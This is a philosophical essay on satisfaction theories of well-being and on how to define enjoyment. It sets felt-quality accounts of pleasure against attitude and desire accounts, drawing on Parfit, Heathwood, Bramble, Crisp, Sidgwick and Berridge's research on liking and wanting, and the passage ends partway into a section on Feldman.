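# Satisfaction theories of well-being and the definition of enjoyment

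## What satisfaction theories claim and what a definition of enjoyment must do

Well-being, which philosophers also call welfare or prudential value, is what is good in itself for a person. A satisfaction theory is any theory on which well-being consists in enjoyment, feeling satisfied, getting what one wants, or being satisfied with one's life. Chris Heathwood (2014), in *Subjective theories of well-being*, traces hedonism, the best known of these theories, to the Indian philosopher Carvaka around 600 BCE and to Aristippus in Greece around 400 BCE. Satisfaction theories all rely on everyday words like "enjoy", "pleasure" and "satisfied", which are surprisingly hard to define without using one another.

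Two phrases in the definition of well-being are important, "for the person" and "in itself". Heathwood, in *Happiness and Well-Being*, illustrates "for the person" with an invented student, Korva. The example assumes that there are strong moral reasons against eating factory-farmed meat. In one future Korva gives it up, her meals disappoint her, her family keeps teasing her, and her health suffers. In the other she goes on eating meat and feels fine about it. The vegetarian future is morally better, but it has less well-being for Korva because well-being concerns only how things go for her.

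The phrase "in itself" excludes whatever helps a person only through its effects. We can test whether something is good in itself by imagining it without its usual effects. Suppose someone wins the lottery and immediately loses all the money in a foolish investment. She seems no better off for having won, so winning is not good in itself.

### Where satisfaction theories fall

The usual way of sorting theories of well-being comes from Derek Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to his *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it consists in getting what one wants. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

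Hedonism and desire theories are both satisfaction theories. So is the view that well-being consists in satisfaction with one's life, a version of which L. W. Sumner defends, though it has no obvious place in the threefold scheme of hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories. Objective-list theories are not satisfaction theories, but their defenders can't ignore the question of what enjoyment is, because enjoyment is on nearly every list. William Frankena's preliminary list of goods, which Heathwood reprints, includes "pleasures and satisfactions of all or certain kinds".

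Dividing the theories into subjective and objective ones fits the material better. On Heathwood's 2014 definition, a theory is subjective if everything it counts as good in itself for a person meets one of two conditions: she has a favourable attitude towards it, or it involves her having a favourable attitude towards something. The second condition covers someone who is happy about her job and her children but has never thought about her own happiness. She has no attitude towards being happy, but being happy about things involves favourable attitudes.

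Desire theories and life-satisfaction theories count as subjective. Hedonism is subjective if pleasure is a kind of liking or wanting. It is objective if pleasure is a feeling, as an itch is, because a person could then have pleasure without caring for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* points out that if pleasure is simply experience the subject wants to continue, hedonism and desire theories become quite hard to tell apart. The definition of enjoyment therefore partly determines what kind of theory one holds, so one can't settle on a theory first and define enjoyment later.

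### Three things called satisfaction

"Satisfaction" can mean at least three things. Felt satisfaction is the experience of being satisfied. Fulfilment occurs when what a person desires comes about, whether or not she knows or feels it. Life satisfaction is a favourable judgement of, or attitude to, one's life as a whole.

A case of Parfit's shows how fulfilling a desire differs from feeling satisfied. He meets a stranger who has a disease believed to be fatal, and he strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit hearing of it. His desire is fulfilled, but he feels no satisfaction. If instead the stranger dies and a letter mistakenly tells Parfit that the stranger recovered, he feels satisfied although his desire is unfulfilled. His view of his own life need not change in either version.

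The most extreme cases are wishes about what happens after one's death. Heathwood wants the human species to continue after he dies, and he doesn't believe in an afterlife. If he is right, the fulfilment of that wish can never bring him any feeling.

Life satisfaction and felt satisfaction can just as easily occur without each other. Heathwood describes a woman with a high-powered career who judges that her life meets or exceeds her ideals but who is, day to day, some mixture of anxious, annoyed and exhausted. In the opposite case, someone is always engaged in what she is doing and never assesses her life as a whole. She has plenty of good days but no life satisfaction, at least until someone asks her to make that assessment.

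Parfit took the stranger's recovery to refute the view that every fulfilled desire benefits the desirer. One repair, his "Success Theory", counts only desires about one's own life. Heathwood objects that this excludes too much. He badly wanted Tiger Woods to win the 2019 Masters, Woods won, and it seems perverse to deny that this was good for Heathwood, even though the tournament was not part of his life. Heathwood proposes that, to benefit, a person need only want something and believe that it is so, even if it isn't. That state is a fourth thing, since it requires neither fulfilment nor, apparently, any feeling.

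Even if these repairs succeed, fulfilment by itself is not enjoyment. A desire theorist may accept this, because she isn't offering an account of enjoyment. But people often treat "her desires were satisfied" as if it meant "she was satisfied", which makes fulfilment look more obviously good for a person than it does in the stranger case. Psychologists face a similar problem. They commonly understand happiness as contentment or life satisfaction, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being observes that positive psychology, the branch of the field that studies happiness, has not yet drawn the conceptual distinctions clearly enough to settle whether it studies well-being.

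### Circular definitions

The natural definition of enjoying something is taking pleasure in it. To take pleasure in something is to find it agreeable, and what is agreeable is whatever one enjoys. This definition is circular, but the circle is easy to miss because each step is true or nearly true.

A definition is circular, in the sense used here, when only someone who already grasps the term can understand or apply the definition. The simplest case is a synonym. "Enjoyment is taking pleasure" may help someone learning English who already knows the word "pleasure", but it doesn't help a fluent speaker who wonders whether Ana enjoyed the climb. Synonyms can still help mark out a topic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) opens by grouping joy, gladness, liking and enjoyment under one heading, then addresses the question of what they have in common.

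Circularity is much harder to spot when it enters a definition through a qualifying condition, because the main clause looks informative. Suppose someone proposes that to enjoy an experience is to want it to go on. A critic mentions a man who is scrolling on his phone at two in the morning and wants to keep scrolling, but isn't enjoying it. The proposer adds that he must want it to go on in the right way. When asked what the right way is, she answers that it is the way one wants enjoyable things to go on. The added condition alone now determines which experiences count as enjoyed, so the reference to wanting contributes nothing to the definition.

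The literature on well-being contains a real example, and Heathwood follows it patch by patch. A thirsty hiker, Audie, badly wants to drink from a stream and doesn't know that it contains giardia parasites. She drinks and is ill for weeks, so getting what she wanted seems to have been bad for her. Many desire theorists therefore count only what a person would want if she knew all the facts. But a fully informed Heathwood might love sea urchin and opera, which the actual Heathwood would hate. The next version accordingly asks what his informed self would want for his actual self. That informed self might despise him and wish him ill. So the theorist adds that the adviser must care only about the advisee's well-being, and Heathwood calls the result "uninformatively circular": nobody can work out what such an adviser would recommend without first knowing what well-being is. Every patch looked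 reasonable when it went on. (Heathwood thinks the first one was unnecessary. Quenching her thirst was good in itself for Audie, and the weeks of illness explain why drinking was bad for her overall.)

Such theorists break a rule that Heathwood states in the 2014 essay, which is that they must describe the ideal conditions in value-neutral terms. Similarly, someone should be able to check each qualifying condition in a definition of enjoyment without having already decided whether the person is enjoying herself.

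A circular definition can be harmless, and even informative, if examples fix the meaning of some of its terms. Darwin heard a child not yet four explain that being in good spirits "is laughing, talking, and kissing." He doubted that anyone could give a truer or more practical definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on pleasure describes a child learning to group sweets, hugs and play together, and to name something that they typically cause. Given such examples, "enjoyment is pleasure, and pleasure is finding things agreeable" is informative because it connects several words to cases the child already recognises. Locke thought that nothing better was available, since we learn what pleasure is only by feeling it.

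Examples such as sweets, hugs and play settle only the clear cases, though. A surgeon might operate for six hours with complete attention, remember no pleasant feeling, and say that evening that she loved every minute. Competent speakers will disagree about whether she enjoyed the operation while it was going on. A dictionary can leave that question open, since it only has to help readers use the word as others do, but a hedonist needs an answer because hedonism implies that how well the afternoon went for the surgeon depends on it. Defining enjoyment as taking pleasure in something won't help, because the same speakers will then disagree about whether she took pleasure in the operation.

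Researchers face the same difficulty when they choose a measure. Some prompt people at random moments of the day and ask how they feel at that moment. Others ask people to evaluate their lives as a whole. The surgeon might give a flat answer when prompted in the fourth hour and a glowing one on the evening questionnaire. To tell which answer bears on her well-being, researchers need an account of what they are trying to measure, and more data won't provide one.

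### Five tests

The first test is independence, which requires that the definition contain no disguised synonym for enjoyment. "Agreeable" is an obvious one, and "rewarding" and "positive experience" are usually no better. A definition may use other mental terms, such as wanting or attending, as long as they can be explained without relying on enjoyment. Some failures are harder to notice. Psychological hedonists hold that the only thing anyone wants for its own sake is her own pleasure. If pleasure is defined as experience one wants for its own sake, their view becomes that the only thing anyone wants for its own sake is experience that she wants for its own sake. A definition that fails the independence test must be rejected, whereas the other four tests can be met to varying degrees.

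A definition of enjoyment must fit the clear cases, including a warm bath, a good mood, following a proof, and playing a tennis match. The bath is bodily and passive. The mood need not be about anything. Following the proof involves little bodily sensation, and the match involves effort, some discomfort, and attention to the ball. Theorists tend to build a definition around one of these cases, stretch it to fit the others, and forget good moods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on pleasure warns against focusing on short episodes, like those caused by sweets and caresses, because the steady background of mood, with its small rises and falls, cumulatively matters most to how life feels. A theorist who decides that there are two kinds of enjoyment must say how much of one equals a given amount of the other.

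The definition must also exclude states that resemble enjoyment, above all compulsion and craving. The standard case for this exclusion test is Parfit's imaginary drug, which is free and always available. Every morning it causes a very strong desire for another dose. Taking it gives no pleasure, but going without it causes severe suffering. An addict who takes it daily gets something he strongly wants each time. If enjoyment were getting what one strongly wants, he would enjoy every dose, but by Parfit's stipulation he does not. Relief from the threatened suffering may be a small enjoyment in its own right, but then its size should depend on the amount of relief, not the strength of the craving.

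We can't identify enjoyment by behaviour either. John Rawls imagined a man whose only pleasure is to count blades of grass. A second man might count just as doggedly because he cannot stop, and get nothing from it. The two would look the same to an observer, but a definition of enjoyment has to distinguish them.

Enjoyment also comes in amounts, so a definition should identify something that varies as enjoyment varies. This is the degree test. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by their intensity and duration, and Heathwood's statement of hedonism uses both. It makes the size of a pleasure some function of the two, and the value of a life the sum over all its pleasures and pains. If the function is multiplication, ten minutes at intensity six equals an hour at intensity one. Adding pleasures this way requires a unit of intensity that means the same thing in the bath and on the tennis court,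 not just a ranking from weaker to stronger. A theorist who defines enjoyment by a feeling can appeal to the strength of the feeling, and one who defines it by desire can appeal to the strength of the desire, but neither appeal is enough to show that the strengths can be added.

To pass the value test, a definition must explain why enjoyment, so defined, is good for the person who experiences it. Many philosophers accept a resonance constraint, which holds that nothing is good in itself for someone unless it connects with some favourable attitude of hers. Heathwood supports it with the story of Henry, who reads that knowledge is one of the basic goods, dutifully masters an entomology textbook, and finds that he is indifferent to what he has learned. It is hard to believe that Henry is better off. If enjoyment is just a sensation, a person could be just as indifferent to it, and it would be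 equally hard to see how it was good for her.

That consideration favours defining enjoyment by attitude, but another counts against it. Aristotle held that we desire things because we think them good, and on that view, explaining their goodness by our desire for them gets the explanation backwards. A hedonist and a desire theorist might agree that pleasant experiences are what is good for people but disagree about why. The hedonist would cite their pleasantness, and the desire theorist would cite the fact that people want them. Neither has to show that enjoyment is the only good, or that it excuses a boy who has fun throwing rocks at a duck.

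A definition can easily pass the value test if it includes value. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick found no feeling common to all his pleasures, so he defined pleasure as feeling that the person apprehends, at the time, as desirable in itself. "Desirable" does not mean the same as "pleasant", and the definition may well be correct. But a hedonist who adopts it explains what is good for people in terms of what they apprehend as good, and she still has to explain what they are apprehending.

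## Defining enjoyment by how it feels

On the most natural view, people who enjoy something apprehend a feeling. A felt-quality theory holds that an experience is a pleasure only because of how it feels. In *Of Modes of Pleasure and Pain*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, John Locke put pleasure among the "simple ideas", roughly those with no parts for a definition to list. We can explain "widow" in terms of marriage and death, but no combination of familiar ideas will convey the taste of pineapple to someone who has never tasted it. Locke thought that pleasure and pain are like the taste, and "cannot be described, nor their names defined".

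Locke also distinguished pleasure from the sensation it comes with. He held that a sensation or a thought can occur by itself or with pleasure or pain. Leonard Katz, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives reasons to think Locke was right. Food pleases a hungry person more than a full one, although it may taste much the same to both. What seems to be the same touch can delight or distress someone, depending on who is touching her. So a felt-quality theorist needn't claim that pleasure is a bodily sensation like an itch.

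G. E. Moore held an especially strict version of the view in 1903. He thought that being pleased is having one definite feeling, which is the same in every degree and kind of pleasure. He held that we cannot define this feeling and can only describe how it relates to other things, much as we can say that yellow is the colour of lemons.

If Locke and Moore are right, it isn't a fault in "enjoyment is taking pleasure" that it only replaces one word with a synonym, because no definition in words could do better. We have to teach the word with samples instead, such as the sweets, hugs and play from which a child learns it. A definition by samples passes the independence test as long as someone without the concept of enjoyment could assemble the samples.

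A teacher could apparently collect samples of enjoyment by watching faces. Katz points out that the child can rely on smiles and laughter, as well as whatever she feels. Darwin observed that good spirits look the same in all peoples and that we recognise them easily.

Pointing is ambiguous, though. Sweets, hugs and play are also things the child wants, adults hand out, and tend to end too soon. A child who took "enjoyment" to mean getting what she wants would agree with her teacher about every sample, and they might not discover that they meant different things until years later, when they disagreed about something like a craving. Locke would answer that the child feels the common element and attaches the word to it. On that view, the samples can teach her the word only if there is a common element to feel.

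### The heterogeneity objection

Doubts about the common element date back to Plato. In his *Philebus*, Socrates remarks that pleasure has a single name but many forms that are quite unlike each other, such as the madman's pleasure and the sober man's pleasure in being sober. Ole Martin Moen quotes the passage in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* and adds his own examples, including candy, massage, scoring a goal, listening to Rachmaninoff and being in love.

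The usual modern example comes from Fred Feldman, who compares the warm, drowsy pleasure of sunbathing with the cold, invigorating pleasure of a beer on a hot day and finds them nothing alike. The pleasures of a warm bath and a mathematical proof differ even more. One's limbs go slack and one's thoughts drift in the bath, while following the proof narrows one's attention, and the best moment may be a sudden sense that a step had to be true.

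Ben Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, states the argument in two premises: felt-quality theories entail that all pleasures feel alike in some way, and there is no way in which all pleasures feel alike. It follows that felt-quality theories are false. The first premise is hard to deny, so whether the argument is sound depends on the second, and the evidence for that is what people report when they introspect.

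Sidgwick had failed to find a common feeling. According to Katz, psychologists who later used introspection as a laboratory method failed to agree on whether pleasure has one feel, several or none, and sometimes found only a bodily sensation.

The reports conflict even about pain. Some people say that toothache, indigestion and a stubbed toe are the same kind of thing, differing in little more than intensity, location, sharpness and rhythm. But they find nothing in common between solving an interesting problem, having sex, hearing good music and eating a good meal. On this view, "pleasure" is just a label for a mix of different things. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard can't find a common element in bodily pains either. She asks what nausea, migraine, menstrual cramps and pinpricks share that makes us call them all pains. People disagree about whether these pains feel alike, even though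 nearly everyone has had several of them.

Enjoyable experiences do have in common that we enjoy them, but this doesn't show that they share an ingredient, which is what Locke needed. Every case of malaria involves a malaria parasite, but cases of illness share no such ingredient, even though the patient is ill in each. Pleasures could likewise share no ingredient even though we enjoy them all. Defining enjoyable experiences as the ones we enjoy would also be circular.

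Still, the critics have to explain how people can tell quickly, and without instruction, whether they enjoy a new experience. Someone who tries durian for the first time can do this without consulting a list. If enjoyed experiences had nothing in common, she would have no basis for classifying a new one. Something must guide her, but it might be a feeling, a wish for more, or a bodily reaction, and we can't tell which from how easily she decides.

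### A pervasive feeling, a general quality or several tones

*The distinctive feeling theory of pleasure* (Bramble, 2011) defends the simplest felt-quality theory, on which an experience is pleasant if it contains a distinctive "pleasant feeling". Bramble notes with some surprise that nobody, except possibly Moore, had explicitly advocated this theory in print, although everyone writing on the subject knew of it and most rejected it.

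Bramble first corrects the critics' version, on which a pleasant experience is one that causes the special feeling. Eating a peach might cause a good feeling much later without having been pleasant at the time, so the feeling must be part of the experience. Suppose that Ana enjoys a recording of Bach and her brother doesn't. On Bramble's theory, the pleasant feeling permeates her experience of the music and is missing from his. It is scattered at extremely low intensities, in places that are hard to attend to, and most instances are "virtually imperceptible" on their own. They also form different patterns on different occasions, which is why Feldman can't find the resemblance between the beach and the beer. As a clearer example, Bramble suggests orgasm, in which the same feeling comes explosively and in a large quantity.

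This answers the objection, because it explains how pleasures could share a feeling that nobody can pick out. But people would report the same thing if there were no such feeling, so their reports can't support it. It also undermines Locke's account of how we learn the word. If most instances are virtually imperceptible, a child can't have learned what "pleasure" means by noticing what they share. She might start from concentrated samples, presumably tickling and sugar. But she would then need some way to tell that a dilute form of the same feeling was present while she followed a proof, and by Bramble's account looking for it won't help much.

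In *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2006), Roger Crisp also defends the view that enjoyment has a special feeling tone, but he doesn't think of the tone as an ingredient. In *Reasons and the Good* (2006), he compares it to colour. Scarlet isn't made of redness plus "colouredness". Being scarlet is a specific way (a determinate) of having the general property of being coloured (a determinable). A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews distinguishes this account from the distinctive feeling view. Crisp thinks his critics compare only the determinates. They notice that sunbathing and drinking beer feel different but overlook that both feel enjoyable, as someone might notice that scarlet and navy look different but overlook that both are colours.

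Bramble argues that the analogy with colour fails. Colour experiences are alike because they are all visual, but pleasures can come through any of the senses or through an emotion. This objection seems unconvincing, because a general feature of experience needn't belong to a single sense. A bright light and a loud bang, for example, are both intense.

Shelly Kagan compares pleasantness to volume. We can rank a symphony, rain and birdsong by loudness even though they sound quite different and loudness isn't itself a kind of sound. Pleasantness could likewise be a dimension along which experiences vary. Bramble replies that a tune is gone if you turn its volume down to nothing, whereas someone who grows bored in the park still has the experience of sitting there. Kagan could accept this difference and keep his main point that experiences can share a dimension without sharing a component.

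Crisp made a better criticism of Kagan in a 2003 workshop draft. Crisp (2003) observed that listeners can group sounds by volume if asked to, because they can hear volume, but that in pleasant experiences "there is no introspectible common property". He thought then that a pleasure is any experience the subject desires in response to how it feels. In his 2006 article of the same title, he argued instead that pleasant experiences do share such a property.

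As a definition, "enjoyable experiences feel enjoyable" fails the independence test. Aaron Smuts, who holds a similar view, openly admits this, writing that to feel good is "well, to feel good". Crisp and Smuts can fall back on examples, as we do with colour. A learner who has seen patches of scarlet, navy and mustard will go on to call other shades colours, and she will agree with nearly everyone else. People agree less about enjoyment than about colour. Competent speakers agree that the bath is enjoyable but disagree about whether the surgeon absorbed in her operation is enjoying it.

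The psychologist Karl Duncker treated hedonic tone as an aspect of the particular sensation that pleases. This has a practical advantage when someone enjoys two things at once, such as hot water and a string quartet. Ivar Labukt (2012) notes in *Hedonic Tone and the Heterogeneity of Pleasure* that she could presumably compare them directly if each has its own tone. She would have trouble telling which she was enjoying more if both contributed to one general feeling.

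Labukt argues that neither introspection nor science clearly rules out a single tone. His main contribution is to argue that if there isn't one, we should conclude that there are several, rather than drop felt quality and define pleasure by liking or wanting, as critics assume they may. Many pleasures would then presumably mix tones, which would help to explain why the tones are so hard to isolate. A meal with friends might have one tone from the food and another from the company.

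This is perhaps the easiest felt-quality theory to believe, but its defenders must explain why only these tones count as pleasure, since other experiences, such as hearing a cello, also have a feel. Labukt answers that the pleasant tones are good in themselves, whatever anyone prefers. This raises the same problem as Sidgwick's definition, because a hedonist who accepts Labukt's answer can no longer say that these experiences are good because they are pleasures.

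Having several tones also makes the degree test harder, because nothing in the theory fixes how much of one equals a given amount of another. But it gives hedonists a new answer to the problem of monotony. If all pleasure feels the same, eighty years in a warm bath should be worth as much as a varied life with the same amount of enjoyment. A hedonist who accepts several irreducibly different tones can claim that having a range of them is itself valuable, though Labukt admits that this claim may be hard to justify.

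### Whether introspection can be trusted

Each of these theories works only if people are bad at observing their own pleasures, and there is a good case that they are. Daniel Haybron, whom both of Bramble's articles quote at length, describes someone who lives with a whining refrigerator and after a while stops hearing it. When the compressor cuts out, the person notices the silence, a painful headache, and the fact that the noise had been spoiling the afternoon. Haybron thinks the person was having an unpleasant experience all along without knowing it. Similarly, tense people often learn that they are tense only when they get a massage.

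Eric Schwitzgebel gives an example in which his wife says that he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He sincerely considers whether he is angry, finds no anger and says so, but he is wrong, as he usually is in such situations. His wife can judge his anger more accurately from his face than he can by introspection.

Katz suggests a mechanism that would make pleasure especially elusive. Psychologists have long thought that focusing on specific information competes with feeling. Brain-imaging work by Marcus Raichle and his collaborators found patterns of resting activity that decrease during demanding tasks, and these patterns may include whatever represents one's current hedonic state. Inspecting one's pleasure closely is a demanding task, so if Katz is right, Sidgwick's method weakened the feeling he was looking for. Katz offers this only as a possibility, and a stronger claim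 would be unwarranted because the link between this resting activity and hedonic state is unconfirmed.

These cases make it plausible that someone can miss a feeling, even a fairly bad one. The reply to the heterogeneity objection, however, depends on a different kind of mistake. Schwitzgebel at the sink doesn't know that he is angry, whereas Feldman on the beach knows that he is enjoying himself and is supposed to have missed a resemblance between this enjoyment and another one. Generations of philosophers would have to have missed the same resemblance while looking for it. That could happen, since people often don't see that two faces have the same nose until somebody tells them. But examples of unnoticed feelings, or of unnoticed refrigerator noise, don't show that it has happened.

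The refrigerator example does suggest a better method, which is to notice what changes when a pleasure stops. In Bramble's park example, the visitor gets bored while the bench and the sunlight stay the same, and she can tell that something has gone. She can try the same thing with a song she has played too often. But she then has to judge from memory whether the same thing went missing in both cases, and Smuts warns that memories of experiences are pale copies. The method therefore gives good evidence, in each case, that pleasantness can leave while the sensations stay, but much weaker evidence about whether the same thing leaves each time.

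Andrew Alwood also worries that discrediting introspection removes a main support for felt-quality theories. They attract people because, as Stuart Rachels says of a twisted ankle, the unpleasantness seems to be right there in the experience. If we are massively mistaken about our experience, we might be mistaken about that too. A felt-quality theorist can therefore discredit introspection only selectively, perhaps by saying that people are fairly good at telling whether an experience is pleasant but poor at telling what its pleasantness consists in. Crisp's change of mind fits this rather well, since he presumably went on enjoying the same things between 2003 and 2006.

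Bramble separates having a pleasure from being aware of it. An "intense" pleasure can then be either one that is hard to miss or one that is highly pleasurable. Orgasm is clearly intense in the first sense. The pleasures of love, learning and art have no bodily location, build up slowly and keep one's attention on something else, so people may notice only a small part of them through introspection. Bramble concludes that these are probably among the greatest pleasures.

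But the same factors would also hide displeasure. The feeling of writing a book builds up slowly while one's mind is elsewhere, and we can't rule out by introspection that the hidden part is mostly strain. If the size of a pleasure is independent of anything the person could report, the theory may pass the degree test in principle, since there is some fact about how much feeling she had, but nobody could discover that fact by asking her.

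### Why a feeling would be good for anyone

Bramble thinks that hedonists in particular need a felt-quality theory. Their best argument, in his view, is that nothing can benefit or harm a person unless it affects her experience. Van Gogh's enormous posthumous fame, for example, did not make his life less unfortunate. But if an experience could become a pleasure merely because its subject came to want it, her pleasures could change while everything felt the same. Hedonists would then have to accept that well-being can change without any change in experience, which contradicts their best argument.

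The value test is nevertheless awkward for felt-quality theories. J. N. Findlay complained in 1961 that if pleasure were a peculiar quality, like loudness or sweetness, it would be "a gross, empirical accident" that we uniformly seek it. Aliens who felt pleasure but were wholly indifferent to it, and who wanted only to have yellow experiences, would seem to have something wrong with them, rather than just being different from us.

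One response is that pleasure by its nature tends to attract. But an ascetic may know that a warm bath on a cold day would be delightful and have no inclination to take one, because he thinks such delights worthless. Bramble prefers Irwin Goldstein's response, which is that we pursue pleasure because we recognise that it is worth having, and that the aliens are odd because they are blind to its value or unmoved by it. A drawback is that this makes simple appetites rather intellectual, since a dog lying in the sun presumably hasn't judged that doing so is worthwhile.

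Katz observes that natural selection may explain why animals that already pursue pleasure came to enjoy nutritious food. It is less clear how it could explain why they pursue pleasure and avoid pain. Animals that pursued pain and avoided pleasure would have been just as well fed if they found nutritious food painful and injuries pleasant.

Heathwood asks why the feeling of pleasure should be good for us when the sensation of white from looking at a page is not. David Sobel finds the idea comic, like insisting that chocolate is a more valuable flavour than strawberry. Bramble answers that a pain still hurts even if the sufferer doesn't mind it or notice it, and that this is why it is bad. He says that nothing explains why the pleasant feeling makes an experience good and the smell of jasmine does not, and that no explanation is needed.

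Explanations have to stop somewhere, and "because it hurts" is a better stopping place than most. But someone who thinks knowledge is good for people whether or not they care about it can also decline to explain further. The resonance constraint was meant to rule out her view, and felt-quality theorists can't appeal to it if they count pains people don't mind and pleasures they don't notice.

### Liking and wanting in the brain

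If introspection can't settle whether the samples share anything, biology might. Katz points out that low mood generally suppresses pleasure and that antidepressant drugs can restore a diminished capacity for it. No comparable disorder affects all of a person's beliefs and nothing else, and no drug restores them. This suggests that pleasures depend on a fairly specific biological system. It doesn't show that they feel alike, because experiences that feel different could depend on the same system.

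The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has tried to observe pleasure through behaviour. He and his colleagues put a sweet or bitter solution into a rat's mouth and record its facial reactions. Sweet tastes produce licking and bitter ones produce gaping, and human infants react similarly. Berridge calls the reaction to sweetness "liking", in quotation marks, because he leaves open whether the animal consciously feels anything.

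He contrasts it with "wanting", the pull that makes an animal go after something. Researchers can separate the two by destroying most of the dopamine, a chemical that neurons use to signal to one another, in a rat's brain. The rat no longer seeks food and will not cross its cage for sugar, but its face reacts as before when the experimenters put sugar in its mouth.

These rats bear directly on the exclusion test because they appear to like something without craving it. Anyone who identifies liking with a tendency to pursue has to explain why they are not a counterexample. The addict on Parfit's imaginary drug craves it without liking it, and Katz notes that real addicts' cravings can persist for a very long time without leading to pleasure when indulged.

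Piotr Winkielman, Berridge and colleagues looked for something similar in people. They flashed happy or angry faces too briefly for participants to notice, then offered them a drink. The faces changed how much people drank, but participants reported no difference in how they felt. Katz describes another such experiment, in which people liked a drink better after a smiling face they were unaware of seeing. He thinks the face produces a positive reaction and that unconscious processes, for lack of a better candidate, attach the pleasantness of that reaction to the next noticeable thing, the drink.

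Felt-quality theorists could read the result in at least three ways. Perhaps the participants had a slight pleasant feeling and failed to notice it, as Haybron failed to notice his refrigerator. Perhaps they had a positive reaction that they didn't feel at all. Or perhaps the faces increased wanting but not liking, so that people were more inclined to drink without enjoying the drink more. We can't tell which reading is right from how much the participants drank, or from their reports, since the first reading assumes that the reports are wrong. If enjoyment is a matter of how things feel, the faces gave people extra enjoyment only on the first reading.

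### Correcting the samples

The circularity problem also arises for the rat experiments. A licking movement might be just a swallowing reflex. The main reason to count it as liking is that sugar produces it and quinine doesn't, and we already believed that creatures enjoy sugar. If Berridge had started with no opinion about which tastes are enjoyable, he would have recorded two sets of mouth movements and had no reason to associate either with pleasure.

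A defender can reply that every science starts this way. People called the stuff in rivers and rain "water" long before anyone knew what it was. Chemists then found that nearly all the samples they examined consisted of H2O, and they used this discovery to correct the original sorting, excluding some clear liquids and including frost. Nobody considers this circular, because the first sorting was only a starting point. Katz similarly holds that our experience may let us refer to pleasure without giving us any deep knowledge of what it is, and that new science could even show that there is no such kind of thing.

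For this to work, researchers need evidence beyond their original list of enjoyable tastes, and they can get some. If a rat licks less as it fills up, just as our own pleasure in food declines, and a rat that was once sick after eating sugar gapes the next time it tastes it, then these reactions depend on something other than sweetness. That may well be liking, and the original list didn't guarantee this result. So the charge of circularity fails against the method, at least for tastes.

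Enjoyment might still differ from water in two ways. First, the samples might not share a single underlying nature. Jade is the standard example, because jewellers had been using the name for two different minerals. If enjoying a bath and enjoying a proof depend on different processes, scientists will have confirmed something like Labukt's several tones, and we will have to decide whether to keep using one word.

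The other, more fundamental difference is that water's appearance is only a clue to what it is, so a liquid could look and taste exactly like water without being water. On a felt-quality theory, anything that feels exactly like enjoyment is enjoyment, because how it feels is all there is to it. A felt-quality theorist can use a brain process as evidence that the feeling is present, but she can't let the process replace the feeling in her definition, as H2O replaced "the clear stuff in rivers". If researchers found the process in someone who was wide awake, reflective and sincerely miserable, she ought to conclude that they had the wrong process, because trusting the process over the misery would mean no longer defining enjoyment by how it feels.

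This problem is worst in the cases where we would most like the method's help. Suppose that some process occurs whenever people taste sugar, lie in a bath or laugh with friends, but not when a mathematician follows a proof that she says she is enjoying. We could conclude that she is mistaken, as people once were about which clear liquids were water, or that the process is only what bodily and sociable pleasures have in common. The method of samples gives us no way to decide, because the proof and the baths were both among the samples and it provides no basis for discarding either.

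## Defining enjoyment by desire or attitude

An attitude theory holds that something is a pleasure because whoever experiences it desires it, likes it or favours it in some other way. On this view, a bath and a proof might both be enjoyable even if they have no feeling or brain process in common. The philosopher C. D. Broad suggested a simple version in 1930, in which to call an experience pleasant is perhaps just to say that one likes it for its other qualities, such as its warmth or sweetness.

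Heathwood argues that attitude theories explain several facts that rival theories have difficulty explaining. Pleasures can be very different from one another because people can like very different things. Attitude theories also explain why nobody seems to experience pleasure on its own. Someone floating in an isolation tank could smell basil and experience nothing else, but it is hard to imagine her experiencing only pleasure, presumably because she would need something to like. Finally, Thorsten enjoys the taste of olives and Heathwood finds it unpleasant, but the taste may be exactly the same for both of them, and only their attitudes to it differ.

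The argument from the isolation tank seems weak, though. Someone could float there in a good mood, thinking about nothing in particular, which is very close to pleasure on its own.

Attitude theorists also disagree about which attitude matters. Sidgwick chose something like a judgement of value. Fred Feldman chose an attitude he declined to define, and Wayne Davis, Richard Warner and Heathwood built their accounts on desire.

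### Apprehending a feeling as desirable

Sidgwick defines pleasure as feeling that a person, at the time of feeling it, apprehends at least implicitly as desirable, considered merely as feeling. The last clause excludes a penitent's remorse. He may think his remorse desirable because it is improving him, but he doesn't think it worth having just for how it feels.

Sidgwick considered and rejected defining pleasure as whatever feeling we try to bring about and keep, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. One objection is that people enjoying a warm bath aren't trying to do anything, although they would probably resist if someone pulled out the plug. Sidgwick's more serious objection was that excitement can add much more to motivation than to pleasure. A gambler trying to win back his losses may be far more determined to stay at the table than a bather is to stay in the water,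 yet enjoy himself less. This is a problem for any theory that measures enjoyment by strength of motivation.

Sidgwick's own definition does better. It passes the exclusion test because an addict can crave a drug without finding anything desirable in how it feels. It also identifies something that could vary with enjoyment, namely how desirable the feeling seems.

But an ascetic who thinks bodily pleasure worthless might get into a warm bath for his bad back, enjoy it, and be annoyed with himself. If apprehending a feeling as desirable means judging that it is desirable, the definition implies that he isn't enjoying the bath. Sidgwick would have to say that the feeling strikes the ascetic as desirable even while he judges that it isn't, much as a straight stick in water looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. That is reasonable, but it is hard to explain how a feeling could strike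 someone as desirable against all his convictions except by saying that he finds it pleasant. So the definition may fail the independence test because of the word "apprehends", even if "desirable" causes no problem.

### Feldman's undefined attitude

Moore and others thought that pleasure was a single uniform sensation. Feldman (1997), in *Utilitarianism, hedonism, and desert*, replies that "there simply is no such feeling", and that a hedonist who valued only that sensation would have to conclude that nothing good has ever happened.

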